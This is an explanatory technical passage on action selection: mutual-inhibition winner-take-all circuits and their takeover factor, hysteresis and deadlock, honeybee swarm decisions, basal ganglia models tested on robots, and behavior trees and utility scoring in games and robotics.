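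Suppose eating has won. With no inhibition from drinking, its output settles at *s*₁/(1 − *α*), so the drinking unit receives *s*₂ minus *β* times that amount. Drinking stays silent until

*s*₂ > *s*₁ × *β*/(1 − *α*).

To take over, a competing drive must be more than *β*/(1 − *α*) times as strong as the current one, where *α* is the strength of self-excitation and *β* is the strength of inhibition between units. This ratio is called the takeover factor. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.6, it is 1.2. A hunger of 10 then gives the eating unit an output of 20, which inhibits drinking by 12, so thirst must exceed 12 before drinking takes over. Ludlow's animal model has no self-excitation (*α* = 0), so the factor equals *β*.

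The takeover factor is greater than 1 exactly when *α* + *β* is greater than 1, so decisive choice and hysteresis come from the same weights. The algebra is short:

*α* + *β* − 1 = (1 − *α*)(takeover factor − 1).

The left side is the rate at which a small lead grows. For a given *α*, a designer can't raise that rate without making the winner harder to displace. Faster units would help, because halving the time constant halves every decision time without changing the factor.

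Jin and Seung (2002), in *Fast computation with spikes in a recurrent neural network*, derived a similar factor for neurons that fire separate spikes. A winner keeps firing alone unless a rival's input is more than 1/*h* times its own, where both inputs are measured from the level needed to make a neuron fire and *h* depends on the weights. At *h* = 1 the network always picks the largest input, whatever state it starts in, but this requires careful tuning. The two-unit model has the same narrow exception to hysteresis at *α* + *β* = 1.

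The mammalian brain seems to use a circuit like this to switch between sleep and waking. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, describes two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, one active in sleep and the other in waking. A third group adjusts the stability of the switch, which small disturbances would otherwise flip too easily.

### Eating and drinking with a factor of 1.2

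Suppose the water in the two-resource problem is three steps from the food and the circuit settles fully between steps. The agent starts at the food with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9. After one bite, hunger is 8 and thirst is 10. Because 10 is more than 1.2 × 8, the agent leaves for the water. It takes two drinks, walks back and takes three bites.

As in Ludlow's model, the bouts lengthen as the needs rise, but here they reach six, the break-even number, only when the needs are in the forties. Neither need then goes above 46. Raising *β* to 1.0 gives the factor of 2 from the earlier example, which kept both needs at 18 or below. If a need of 40 were fatal, the agent would die with a factor of 1.2, even though the circuit chooses decisively at every step.

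The weights can also differ from pair to pair, and Redgrave and colleagues note that tuning them can produce complex patterns of dominance. Unequal weights can, for example, give priority to escaping danger. Suppose eating inhibits escape with a weight of only 0.1, while escape inhibits eating with a weight of 3. At a hunger of 15, the eating unit's output of 30 inhibits escape by just 3, so any threat with a salience above 3 activates the escape unit. That unit's output then rises above 6, which is enough to silence eating. Under a uniform margin of 9, the threat would have had to reach 24.

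### Close contests, speed and accuracy

The circuit takes longer to pick a winner when the competitors are closer in strength. With *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and both units starting at zero, a hunger of 10 silences a thirst of 9 after 10 time constants. It takes about 30 time constants to silence a thirst of 9.9 and about 52 to silence one of 9.99. Each further tenfold reduction in the lead adds 23 time constants.

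Stronger inhibition speeds this up, but it also amplifies noise. In the table, *α* is 0.5, hunger is 10 and thirst is 9. The last column gives the approximate chance that eating wins if noise, acting alone, would give the difference between the units a standard deviation of 3 after one time constant.

| *β* | Takeover factor | Time to choose, without noise | Chance of choosing the larger need |
|---|---|---|---|
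| 0.5 | 1.0 | 19 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 75% |

At a *β* of 0.5, the circuit adds up the difference in its inputs over time, so early and late noise count equally and tend to cancel. At higher values, the earliest fluctuations grow fastest and often determine the choice. Marshall and colleagues point out that a *β* of 0.5 approximates the statistically optimal test for a single decision on noisy evidence. Their animals, which had to switch repeatedly and were penalized for each switch, did better with stronger inhibition. An agent choosing between food and water has less to gain from accuracy, because when hunger and thirst are nearly equal it hardly matters which it satisfies first.

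In the model in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits* (Roach, Churchland and Engel, 2023), the same trade-off depends on how specifically the inhibitory neurons target one choice or the other. The number of options also affects it. *Robust parallel decision-making in neural circuits with nonlinear inhibition* (Kriener, Chaudhuri and Fiete, 2020) cites theoretical results that the best length of time to spend choosing among *N* imperfectly known options grows as log *N*, so going from 10 options to 100 only doubles it.

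Jin and Seung's network avoids the slowdown because the competition ends as soon as the eventual winner fires once. When inputs are close in strength, however, the network's initial state strongly influences which neuron wins.

### Deadlock

If hunger and thirst are both exactly 10, the two units with a *β* of 0.6 settle at equal outputs of 9.1 and stay there. In this deadlock, unlike in dithering, the agent never commits to either behavior, even briefly. Marshall and colleagues avoided it by starting their simulated animals with slightly unequal deficits. Growing needs may not break the tie, since an agent standing halfway between food and water gets hungrier and thirstier at the same rate.

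Noise breaks the balance between the units only if *α* + *β* is greater than 1. A chance difference of 0.01 then grows until one unit is silent, which takes about 75 time constants. If the sum is less than 1, the circuit returns to balance after every disturbance.

Some networks are designed to depend on randomness. *Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network in which many identical neurons compete and, under strong inhibition, drop out at random. The network has a fair chance of reaching a moment when exactly one neuron is firing, after a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the number of competitors. Self-excitation then keeps that neuron active. If all the remaining neurons drop out together, the competition restarts.

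### Bee swarms that wait for something better

A deadlock can be useful when neither option is worth having, a situation honeybee swarms face when looking for a nest site. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes how scouts that have found a site recruit others to it by dancing, and deliver "stop signals" to bees dancing for a rival site. A bee that receives several stop signals becomes uncommitted. The swarm decides when enough scouts support one site.

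Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyzed a model of this process. Take two sites of equal quality *q*. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the fractions of scouts committed to each, *u* the uncommitted fraction and *σ* the strength of the stop signal. Then

d*b*₁/d*t* = *qu* − *b*₁/*q* + *qub*₁ − *σb*₁*b*₂,

and the equation for *b*₂ mirrors it. The four terms represent discovery, abandonment, recruitment and stop signals. In the difference between the two equations, discovery and the stop signals cancel, and what remains grows at the rate *qu* − 1/*q*. The stop signals still matter because they return bees to the uncommitted pool. That raises *u*, and with more bees to recruit, a small lead grows. Setting the rate to zero gives the critical strength of the stop signal, for *q* above 1:

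*σ** = 4*q*³/(*q*² − 1)².

The critical strength is about 3.6 for sites of quality 2 and 1.7 for sites of quality 3. A swarm with *σ* at 3 therefore stays deadlocked between two sites of quality 2 but picks one at random if both have quality 3. For high qualities, the critical strength is close to 4/*q*, which agrees with the inverse relation that *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) reports.

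In one simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm deadlocked between two poor sites until it discovered a better third one, which it then chose. If nothing better turns up, the swarm can force a decision by gradually increasing its stop signaling. As in the two-unit circuit, however, stronger signaling means the sites must differ more before the swarm reliably picks the better one.

The two-unit circuit lacks this sensitivity to value. It makes a choice whether the saliences are 10 and 9 or 1 and 0.9, and takes equally long in both cases. A designer might prefer the bees' rule for an agent with other things to do, because the agent could then groom or explore when two competing needs are both mild.

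Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, applied the bee equations to a single simulated robot that had to keep visiting two places. The urgency of visiting each place followed the robot's distance from it, with a lag. For a wide range of settings, the robot alternated steadily between the two. With other settings it ended in a stable deadlock, so even a rule that breaks ties between good options needs suitable feedback from the task. *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023), a study of small robots, suggests that a swarm that detects a deadlock can also break it by halting exploration or relying more on social interactions.

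### Maximum, softmax and circuit

Programmers sometimes call any rule that picks the highest number winner-take-all. A plain maximum does pick the highest number, but it has no memory. A softmax turns saliences into shares that add up to 1:

share of *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

where the "temperature" *T* sets how evenly the shares are spread. An agent can use the shares as probabilities or as weights for blending commands. With *T* = 1, saliences of 10 and 9 give shares of 73% and 27%. An agent that draws afresh at every step would then have a 27% chance of leaving its food each time. Lowering *T* brings the softmax closer to a plain maximum, but no temperature gives it hysteresis.

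Running each rule twice on the same saliences, from different starting states, tells them apart. Here hunger is 10 and thirst 11.

| Rule | Agent was eating | Agent was drinking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum | Drinks | Drinks |
| Softmax, *T* = 1 | Drinks with probability 73% | Drinks with probability 73% |
| Two-unit circuit, factor 1.2 | Eats | Drinks |

*How the fly holds a single goal* (2026) applies this test to models of a fly's brain circuit for choosing a direction. Each model received two competing goals and started near one or the other. A model counted as winner-take-all if its final directions differed by more than 60°, and did not if they differed by less than 30°. For a control circuit built to latch onto one goal, the difference was 114°. The paper attributes the fly's single goal to normalization rather than winner-take-all selection. In normalization, the total activity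 scales down every signal. A single clear output is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has hysteresis.

### The cost of wiring

Full mutual inhibition among ten controllers needs 90 links, while a central switch needs 20. Snaith and Holland made this comparison in 1990. Prescott adds that the difference matters more in large brains, because geometry prevents a growing brain from keeping the same density of connections between distant areas, yet those areas still compete for the same muscles.

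But competitors can share their inhibition. Chicca (2007) summarizes a 1977 design by Amari and Arbib in which all units excite a single inhibitory unit, which inhibits them all. If the inhibitory unit responds quickly, this design can reproduce the two-unit circuit exactly. The inhibitory unit also inhibits the winner, so the winner needs extra self-excitation to compensate. A self-excitation of 1.1 and a shared inhibition of 0.6 leave a net *α* of 0.5, and the takeover factor is again 1.2. Ten competitors need ten links to the inhibitory unit and ten back, for a total of 20, the same as a central switch. Both mutual-inhibition designs also need one self-exciting link per unit.

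With shared inhibition, a designer can make a controller generally easy or hard to suppress, but can't set the weight for each pair independently. In a brain, the inhibitory neurons also have to reach all the competitors, and *Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits* (2011) notes that this requirement limits the size of a single circuit.

Larger systems can keep the competition local. If ten controllers form two groups of five, they need 20 inhibitory links within each group and 2 between the groups, for a total of 42. Another ten links would let each group enable its own members. Competitors may not need to be fully connected. *Network Structure And Input Integration In Competing Firing Rate Models For Decision-Making* describes simulations in which sparsely connected networks still made accurate decisions.

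The wiring argument therefore counts against full mutual inhibition over long distances, but much less against winner-take-all competition in general. It hardly applies to controllers that run in one computer program, where an extra link needs almost no additional resources. Shared inhibition also makes central and distributed arbiters harder to distinguish, because a unit connected to every competitor is itself a central component. The subthalamic nucleus is a similar component in the GPR model.

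## The basal ganglia model against simpler selectors in robots

The GPR model and a selector that simply takes the highest salience usually pick the same controller when one salience is far above the rest. They differ when saliences are close, because feedback through the thalamus makes the GPR model persist with its current choice. *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection* (Girard, Cuzin and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this persistence helps by running both selectors on the same robot.

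### A survival task on a Lego robot

The robot, built from Lego Mindstorms, drove around a walled floor of 2 by 1.6 meters. Most of the floor was gray. Two tiles darkened toward a black center, where the robot could "ingest" food, and two brightened toward a white center, where it could "digest" it. Ingesting filled a store of potential energy, and digesting converted it into usable energy. Each store held up to 255 units. Ordinary activity used 0.5 units of energy a second, so a robot that started with full energy and never reloaded would "die" after eight and a half minutes.

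This is a two-resource problem, but it differs from eating and drinking in two ways. Digesting was useless until the robot had ingested something. The robot also had no map and found the tiles by wandering at random, so leaving one too early could mean a long search.

In the first experiment, the robot could wander, ingest, digest or avoid obstacles. The plain rule ran the behavior with the highest salience and continued the previous behavior if there was a tie. The GPR model can partly release several behaviors at once and mix their commands, but Girard and colleagues disabled the mixing and ran only the least inhibited behavior. The experiment therefore compared only how the two selectors chose a behavior.

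They made nine runs with the GPR model and ten with the plain rule. A run counted as successful if the robot survived for an hour, and every run succeeded. The table also includes a later experiment, described below, in which the robot could rest.

| Median | GPR | Plain rule | GPR, with resting | Plain rule, with resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an ingesting bout | 17 s | 10 s | 21 s | 11 s |
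| Ingesting bouts per hour | 29 | 41 | 27 | 52 |
| Energy (1 = full) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Potential energy (1 = full) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The original results give the first two bout lengths, 253 and 141, without a unit. These must be computation cycles, which ran at about 14.5 a second, because 29 bouts of 253 seconds would take more than two hours.

The GPR robot ate for longer at a time and kept its potential energy above 95% of the maximum for 25% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the plain-rule robot. But the robots didn't differ significantly in the median levels of their two stores or in the rate at which they took in food. The plain-rule robot made up for its shorter meals by eating more often, which worked because the food never ran out and searching used no more energy than eating.

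The salience formulas explain why its meals were short. Let *p* be potential energy and *e* energy, both as fractions of a full store, and let *d* be the darkness of the floor, from 0 for gray to 1 for black. Away from walls, the plain rule compared

ingest = 3*d*(1 − *p*)
wander = 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.7(1 − *e*).

With energy at its median of 0.77, the robot leaves the black center to wander once potential energy passes 94%. If it has stopped where the floor is only half as dark, it leaves at 84%. In the GPR robot, feedback added up to 0.4 to the salience of ingesting during a meal, so the robot could fill the store completely.

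### Grooming and resting

The second experiment added grooming, which had no effect on energy. A "dirtiness" variable rose by 1 unit a second and fell by 4 units a second during grooming. On a black tile, a hungry, dirty robot using the plain rule alternated between ingesting and grooming. Girard and colleagues could adjust the GPR model's feedback weights to make the robot either persist with each activity or switch rapidly.

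They presented this as an illustration and did not report the number of runs or a statistical test. The alternation also did little harm, since the robot could groom without leaving its food.

The third experiment replaced grooming with resting, which halved energy use. Every robot again survived, in five runs with the GPR model and six with the plain rule. The robots rested about equally often, but the median rest lasted about 119 seconds with the GPR model and 33 seconds with the plain rule. The GPR robot therefore extracted 18% less potential energy from its environment, yet it kept its store of potential energy above 95% for more than 45% of the time. Its median energy was slightly lower than the other robot's, but it had a larger reserve of potential energy to convert. This is the study's best evidence that persistence helped, because the robot met its needs with less work.

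Girard and colleagues also noticed an unplanned advantage of the GPR robot. Slow communication between the robot and its computer often made the plain-rule robot overshoot the center of a tile. As the GPR robot drove onto a tile, the change in shade started to build up feedback for ingesting or digesting before either was strong enough to be selected. The robot could then switch faster at the center, and generally stopped closer to it.

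### Was the comparison fair?

The plain rule that the model was compared with had no persistence. The experiments therefore show what persistence can do for this robot, but not that a model of the basal ganglia is needed to provide it. Girard and colleagues concede that a simple feedback loop could add persistence to the plain rule, but argue that the loop would then need a control mechanism to prevent overload.

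A fixed bonus for the active behavior, like the margin in the two-resource problem, avoids the runaway growth they worry about. Adding 0.1 to ingesting during a meal would keep the plain-rule robot at the black center until potential energy reached 98% instead of 94%. A bonus of 0.4 would be too large, because the robot would fill its store and then stay on the tile until its energy had dropped from 77% to 43%, which takes almost three minutes. Nobody ran this version, so we don't know how much of the GPR robot's advantage would remain.

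The salience weights also differed. Girard and colleagues tuned both robots by hand, aiming for settings close to the best for each, but it is unclear whether either robot got there. The GPR robot's wandering weights were 0.8 and 0.9, and the plain-rule robot's were 0.5 and 0.7. With the higher weights, the plain-rule robot would have left the black center at 91%, so the difference favored the plain-rule robot, at least for meal length.

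Persistence can also be dangerous. A robot gains nothing by trying to ingest on a gray floor or with a full store, and if feedback keeps the attempt going, it can starve, like the agent at the empty dish. To prevent this, Girard and colleagues multiplied darkness by the shortage of potential energy, so this part of the salience is zero if either is absent. Some of the GPR robot's good behavior therefore came from the salience formula, which the plain rule also used.

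### Two successors

Girard returned to the survival task in 2008 with Nicolas Tabareau and others, in *Where neuroscience and dynamic system theory meet autonomous robotics*. Their new basal ganglia model includes connections that earlier models usually left out. On a robot, it avoided dithering and saved energy compared with an if-then-else rule. Such a rule is a fixed ranking, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one in 2003 unless the rule also had memory.

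The contracting basal ganglia model was designed using contraction theory, which concerns systems whose long-run behaviour doesn't depend on their starting state. Given the same saliences, the model always settles at the same outputs, whatever it selected before. Any lasting persistence therefore has to come from the saliences, whereas the extended GPR model has hysteresis of its own.

The Lego robot was also limited because it found food by chance. Girard, Filliat and colleagues, in *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, gave a simulated robot a map and two connected copies of the GPR circuit. The first selects a single act to run, such as ingesting or digesting. The second has 36 channels, one for every 10 degrees of direction, and steers by a weighted sum of all the directions released beyond a threshold. When the first circuit selects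 an act, its subthalamic activity also raises the outputs of the second, which stops the robot from moving away from food while it eats.

Using a map adds another need that competes for control of the robot. The robot becomes disoriented in unfamiliar areas, and its map becomes unreliable unless it regularly returns to places it knows, so it must balance exploring and reorienting against maintaining its two energy stores. In one test environment, a short path leads to one resource and a longer path leads to two. An agent that served only its most urgent need would not weigh this choice properly.

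### Foraging with a gripper

Prescott and colleagues gave the GPR model a longer sequence of actions to carry out. Their robot was a Khepera, a cylinder 6 cm across with two wheels and a gripper. The task imitates the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar box. The rat keeps to the walls at first, and later carries food from the middle to a corner. The arena was 55 cm square, with small cylinders as food and lit corners as nests.

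The robot had five controllers: one each for seeking a cylinder, picking it up, seeking a wall, following the wall and depositing the cylinder. Simulated fear started high and declined, while simulated hunger rose and then fell after each deposit. No controller stored the order of the actions. Each action changed what the robot sensed, which changed the saliences and triggered the next action. A complete foraging sequence took between 24 and 126 seconds, with a median of 37.

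In five trials of 300 seconds, the model made about 10,000 selections. Of these, 84.4% were clean, 9.7% released a behavior only partly and 5.9% released none. On 10.1% of time steps, the robot continued its current behavior even though a rival had a higher salience. A selector that always picks the highest salience would have switched. This persistence, or hysteresis, is strongest at intermediate saliences, where the robot spent most of its time, with an average winning salience of 0.475. Prescott and colleagues didn't test another selector on this robot, so we can't tell from these figures whether the persistence helped it forage.

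### Busy signals

Feedback from the selector wasn't enough to keep the robot from abandoning a behavior partway through. To pick up a cylinder, the robot approaches it slowly, backs away while opening the gripper, lowers the arm, closes the gripper and raises the arm again. Its proximity sensors reach only about 25 mm, so it can no longer detect the cylinder when it backs away. That makes picking up less salient and seeking more salient, just as the robot is about to grasp the cylinder.

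Prescott and colleagues solved this with a busy signal, which a controller adds to its own salience while it has something to finish. Their published formulas show how much difference the signal makes. In the table, hunger is 0.5, fear is zero and the gripper is empty.

| Situation | Salience of picking up | Salience of seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder in view | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Backed away, no busy signal | 0.28 | 0.47 |
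| Backed away, with busy signal | 1.06 | 0.47 |

Hysteresis alone probably wouldn't stop a rival behavior from interrupting the grasp. In the earlier calculation with the GPR equations, an agent whose current behavior had a salience of 0.3 switched when a rival's salience reached about 0.43.

After the gripper closes, the main reason for picking up has gone, but the busy signal continues until the arm is upright. Depositing a cylinder has a similar signal. Wall-following produces a busy signal when only one sensor detects a surface, so a brief gap in the readings doesn't end the behavior.

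These signals give the selector information about progress that it can't get from hunger or the sight of food. They also require each controller to detect when it is partway through an action. In this robot, the central arbiter provides some of the persistence, but the controllers provide the persistence needed to complete a grasp.

An alternative is a lock, which keeps rivals out until the current act is finished. Computer operating systems often use locks for shared resources, but a lock shuts out even urgent rivals. Prescott and colleagues point to the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission, whose computer had a related problem called priority inversion. In priority inversion, an urgent task waits for a resource that a less urgent task holds, while other tasks keep the holder from finishing. A busy signal lets a strong enough rival interrupt the current act.

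### When every salience is high

Prescott and colleagues then raised every salience by 0.4 and ran five trials of 120 seconds. The robot never completed a foraging sequence. On average, it started seeking 14.6 times per trial and picking up 14.4 times, compared with 3.6 times each in the longer, normal trials. It approached a cylinder, backed away as if to grasp it, then drove forward again without gripping it, sometimes pushing it along.

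The breakdown starts when the robot backs away. In the example above, the salience of seeking is now 0.87. The salience of picking up is 1.46 with its busy signal, but the model's cortical signal can't exceed 1, so the difference that reaches the basal ganglia is much smaller than before. The model briefly releases both behaviors. The second open channel increases activity in the thalamic reticular nucleus, which inhibits the thalamic feedback to picking up.

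An internal clock times the steps of picking up and the busy signal, and it runs only while that feedback arrives. When the feedback stops, the clock resets and the busy signal disappears. The salience of picking up drops to 0.68, below the 0.87 of seeking, so seeking takes over. The robot drives forward, finds the cylinder and starts again.

A rule that simply picks the action with the highest salience would be unaffected by an equal rise in every salience. Picking up would still win by 1.46 to 0.87 if its busy signal ran on a clock that didn't depend on the selector. The robot might therefore have finished the grasp with this simpler rule where it failed with the GPR model, although nobody has tried the rule on this robot.

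Prescott and colleagues liken the result to the behavior of animals in strong conflict, which may perform only the first part of an act or alternate between two acts. They also relate it to the finding that performance tends to be best at intermediate arousal. The similarity to animals gives some support to the model as an account of biology, but many faulty selectors would also alternate. An engineer using the model would need to keep the saliences out of this range.

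### Dopamine and partly open gates

The dopamine level changes how far the model opens its gates, and so which saliences it can handle. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* tested the Khepera at 18 levels, with five two-minute trials at each. To succeed, the robot had to find and follow a wall and later deliver a cylinder to a nest. It succeeded in all 30 trials at levels from 0.20 to 0.28, and in none at 0.46 or at levels up to 0.12. Most of the other levels gave mixed results.

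At low levels, the gates opened only partly and the robot moved slowly or stopped. The pick-up behavior often ended before the arm was upright (in 80% of trials at a level of 0.12). The robot then treated its own arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended. At high levels, commands from losing controllers leaked through, and the robot missed cylinders and lost contact with walls.

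Hunger also affected whether the robot succeeded. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the robot had found its cylinder after an average of 67 seconds in successful trials and 52 seconds in failed ones. The longer search left it hungrier, and the higher salience helped keep the grasp going. At levels of 0.40 and 0.43 the pattern reversed, and the averages were 37 seconds for successes and 63 for failures. A dopamine setting that works for a mildly hungry robot can therefore fail for a very hungry one.

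The study also ran 90 trials in which a hard filter after the basal ganglia model opened the winner's gate fully and closed all the others. The filter still took its winner from the model, so these trials did not test a plain maximum on the saliences. At levels of 0.40 and 0.43, the robot needed an average of 21 bouts to complete its first avoidance and foraging sequences with partly open gates and 9 with the filter; the minimum was 7.

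The filter also made the robot more persistent. At levels of 0.31 and above, the robot switched from avoidance to foraging after 45 seconds on average, compared with 32 seconds without the filter. Without the filter, leaked commands from the seeking controller pushed the robot off course until it lost contact with the wall. The salience of wall-following then dropped, and seeking took over early.

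## Behavior trees and utility scores in games and robots

Game developers have to solve the action selection problem where players can see the results. An enemy that keeps switching between attacking and taking cover looks broken. In *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, an account of the computer-controlled characters in the shooter Halo 2, Isla (2005) insists that developers must always avoid such dithering. Two methods are common in games. A behavior tree extends the fixed ranking of controllers, while utility-based selection scores every action and compares the scores, much as the GPR model compares saliences.

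### How ticks move through a tree

A behavior tree has conditions and actions at the ends of its branches, and the nodes above them determine which ones run. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) describe the standard form in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*. The root sends a signal called a tick at regular intervals, and the nodes pass it down. An action runs only while it receives ticks. Every node that receives a tick immediately returns success, failure or running to the node above it.

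| Node | Response to a tick | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Ticks its children from left to right until one fails or is running | All children succeed | One child fails |
| Fallback | Ticks its children from left to right until one succeeds or is running | One child succeeds | All children fail |
| Parallel | Ticks all *N* children | At least *M* succeed | More than *N* − *M* fail |
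| Condition | Checks whether something is true | It is true | It is false |
| Action | Carries out a command | The command is complete | It cannot be completed |

A parallel node runs its children at the same time and succeeds when *M* of them succeed, where *M* is a number the designer chooses. It fails once *M* successes are no longer possible. Parallel nodes suit actions that use different resources, such as driving and recording video. If two children both drive the wheels, the node does not resolve the conflict.

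Suppose a guard robot has a fallback at its root with three branches, in this order:

1. A sequence that checks whether the battery is below 20% and then runs Charge, which includes driving to the dock.
2. A sequence that checks whether an intruder is within 10 meters and then runs Follow.
3. The action Patrol.

When the battery is at 60% and nobody is nearby, a tick first reaches the battery condition, which returns failure. The first sequence fails without ticking Charge, so the fallback tries the second branch, which also fails because nobody is nearby. The tick then reaches Patrol, which starts driving and returns running. If an intruder comes close, the next tick goes to Follow and doesn't reach Patrol, so the patrol stops without the designer having to write a rule for stopping it.

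### Rechecking, memory and flicker

The guard robot's tree rechecks its conditions on every tick. Colledanchise and Ögren use the example of a robot that finds a ball, picks it up and carries it to a bin to show why this is useful. If someone takes the ball from the gripper along the way and throws it on the floor, the condition "ball close" fails, so the robot stops driving to the bin and approaches the ball again.

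A node with memory skips any child that has already returned success or failure, until the node itself finishes. If the robot's tree had used such nodes throughout, the robot would have continued to the bin with an empty gripper. Colledanchise and Ögren recommend memory only where nothing unexpected can undo a completed step, as on a closed production line where an arm picks, moves and places parts.

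But rechecking also makes a tree switch back and forth between actions when a condition stays near its threshold. Once the guard robot has charged to 20%, the battery condition fails and Patrol starts. Driving soon brings the battery back below 20%, and the robot returns to the dock. It never runs out of power, but it stays close to the dock. The robot also alternates between following and patrolling when an intruder stands almost exactly 10 meters away and the distance reading wavers.

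Colledanchise and Ögren discuss a battery example like this one and solve it by making the robot charge to 100% before it resumes work. Adding memory to the guard robot's first sequence has the same effect. Once the battery condition succeeds, the sequence keeps ticking Charge until the battery is full. Charge must return failure if someone unplugs the robot, because the sequence no longer checks anything else.

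### From Halo 2 to robots

The core structure in Halo 2 contained about 50 behaviors. Isla considered choosing among them by score, with a bonus for the previous winner to prevent dithering. In his view, a designer can tune scores to put two or three behaviors in a specific order of priority, but this becomes almost impossible with twenty or more. Halo 2 therefore classified each behavior as relevant or not and, most often, used a ranked list to choose among the relevant ones. The highest-ranked relevant behavior ran, and any behavior ranked above it could interrupt it as soon as that behavior became relevant.

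Some priorities depended on the situation. A character normally fought rather than getting into a nearby vehicle, but it was supposed to get in if the player was already inside. The developers handled this with an "impulse", an extra entry above fighting in the priority list. This entry applied only when the player was in the vehicle, and it ran the usual behavior for getting in. They could also add impulses temporarily. When a leader died, for example, an impulse to flee entered the list for one or two seconds. Its place in the list was fixed, so it couldn't interrupt a character that was getting into the player's vehicle.

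The ranked list uses the same idea as the simplest form of subsumption. Colledanchise and Ögren show that a behavior tree can reproduce any such ranking of controllers. Each controller becomes an action that returns "running" when it requests control of the body and "failure" otherwise, and a fallback node holds these actions in order of rank.

Behavior trees can also reproduce decision trees, which are nested if-then-else questions. Each question becomes a fallback with two children. The first is a sequence containing the condition and the "then" branch, and the second is the "else" branch. The actions must always return "running", because a failed "then" action would otherwise send the tick to the "else" branch.

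These results show what trees can express, but they don't guarantee good behavior. If a designer converts the earlier ranking of drinking above eating into a tree, the agent still moves back and forth beside its water until it starves.

Behavior trees and finite-state machines can each reproduce any behavior of the other, but trees are easier to maintain. A state machine that can switch between any two of its ten states needs 90 transitions, and a programmer who removes a state has to revise every transition that led to it. In a tree, a branch returns its result to the node above, which determines what happens next, so the branch needs no information about its neighbors.

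Behavior trees spread to robotics largely because of this modularity. Colledanchise and Ögren list uses in an autonomous truck project at Scania, the home robot JIBO and the Intera software of Rethink Robotics, a company Brooks co-founded. The Swedish university KTH used trees in the Amazon Picking Challenge, where robots take products off shelves, and in 2015 it did best of the four teams using the same type of robot. By 2020 there was enough work for a survey, *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, and a study of robotics applications, *Behavior Trees in Action*, both published that year.

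The developers in these examples valued readable trees, reusable parts and the ease of combining code from different programmers. This is good evidence that trees are convenient to build with, but little evidence about whether the robots switched tasks more sensibly than they would have with another selector.

### Building a tree backward from a goal

A program can also build a tree. In the method Colledanchise and Ögren call backchaining, the program starts with the goal as a condition, finds an action that would achieve it, and adds the conditions that action needs. It then treats each of those conditions as a new goal. For drinking, the result is a fallback that first checks whether the agent is no longer thirsty. If the check fails, the fallback ticks a sequence that gets the agent to the water and then runs Drink. The first step of that sequence is another fallback, which checks whether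 the agent is at the water and makes it walk there only if it isn't.

Maes's network used the same information about conditions and effects, but Tyrrell found that walking to a resource could gain more activation than using one the agent had already reached. That can't happen within this branch of the tree, because walking receives no ticks once the agent is at the water.

Backchaining doesn't prevent flicker. "Not thirsty" is still a condition with a threshold, and the agent will hover around that threshold unless it keeps drinking well past it. A tree written by a language model would need checking for the same fault, because the flickering version of the guard robot's tree is simple and contains no obvious error.

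### Scores from response curves

Utility-based selection replaces yes-or-no conditions with numbers. *Design Patterns for the Configuration of Utility-Based AI* (Dill, Pursel and colleagues, 2012) describes it for characters in military training simulations. The program lists the available options, scores each one for the current situation and uses the scores to select one.

A response curve converts a fact about the game into a score. Dill and colleagues suggest scoring the importance of reloading as the cube of the fraction of ammunition used. With a magazine of 28 rounds, the score is 0.125 when 14 remain, about 0.42 when seven remain and about 0.8 when two remain. The character therefore has little reason to reload early, but the urgency grows quickly as the magazine empties.

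Most actions depend on several such facts, which game developers call considerations. *Utility systems* explains that designers usually convert each one to a number between 0 and 1, so that a change of units doesn't alter how much it counts. If a programmer switched food temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, for instance, a hot meal would drop from 160 to 71, and characters choosing by the raw number might starve because food would score less than half as high.

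Designers then have to combine the considerations. Adding them favors actions with more considerations. Multiplying keeps the result between 0 and 1 but favors actions with fewer, since three considerations of 0.8 give 0.51, which is less than a single consideration of 0.6. Averaging the three gives 0.8 and avoids this bias, but a zero no longer rules an action out. For a starving agent at an empty dish, eating might score 1 for hunger and 0 for available food. The product is 0, but the average is 0.5, which could keep the agent at the dish.

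The simplest final step is to pick the action with the highest score. In many games this makes characters too predictable, so designers have the game choose at random among the better options, with probabilities proportional to their scores.

### A decision with and without a bonus

In the two-resource problem, let the urgency of a need be the square of the need divided by 20, and treat a need of 20 as fatal. A second consideration is closeness, which is 1 at the resource and falls by 0.1 with each step of distance. With food and water three steps apart, the scores for an agent at its food are

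eat = (hunger/20)² × 1
drink = (thirst/20)² × 0.7.

The table shows the agent from its usual starting point onward. The last column includes an inertia bonus of 0.2 for eating because the agent is already doing it.

| Bites taken | Hunger | Thirst | Drink | Eat, no bonus | Eat, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0.142 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.175 | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 0.212 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
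| 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.252 | 0.040 | 0.240 |

Without the bonus, the agent leaves after one bite. Closeness to the food provides some persistence, because thirst has to reach about 1.2 times hunger before the agent leaves. Later bouts last three bites or three drinks, but that is too short to make up for a six-step round trip, and thirst reaches 20 on the 26th step.

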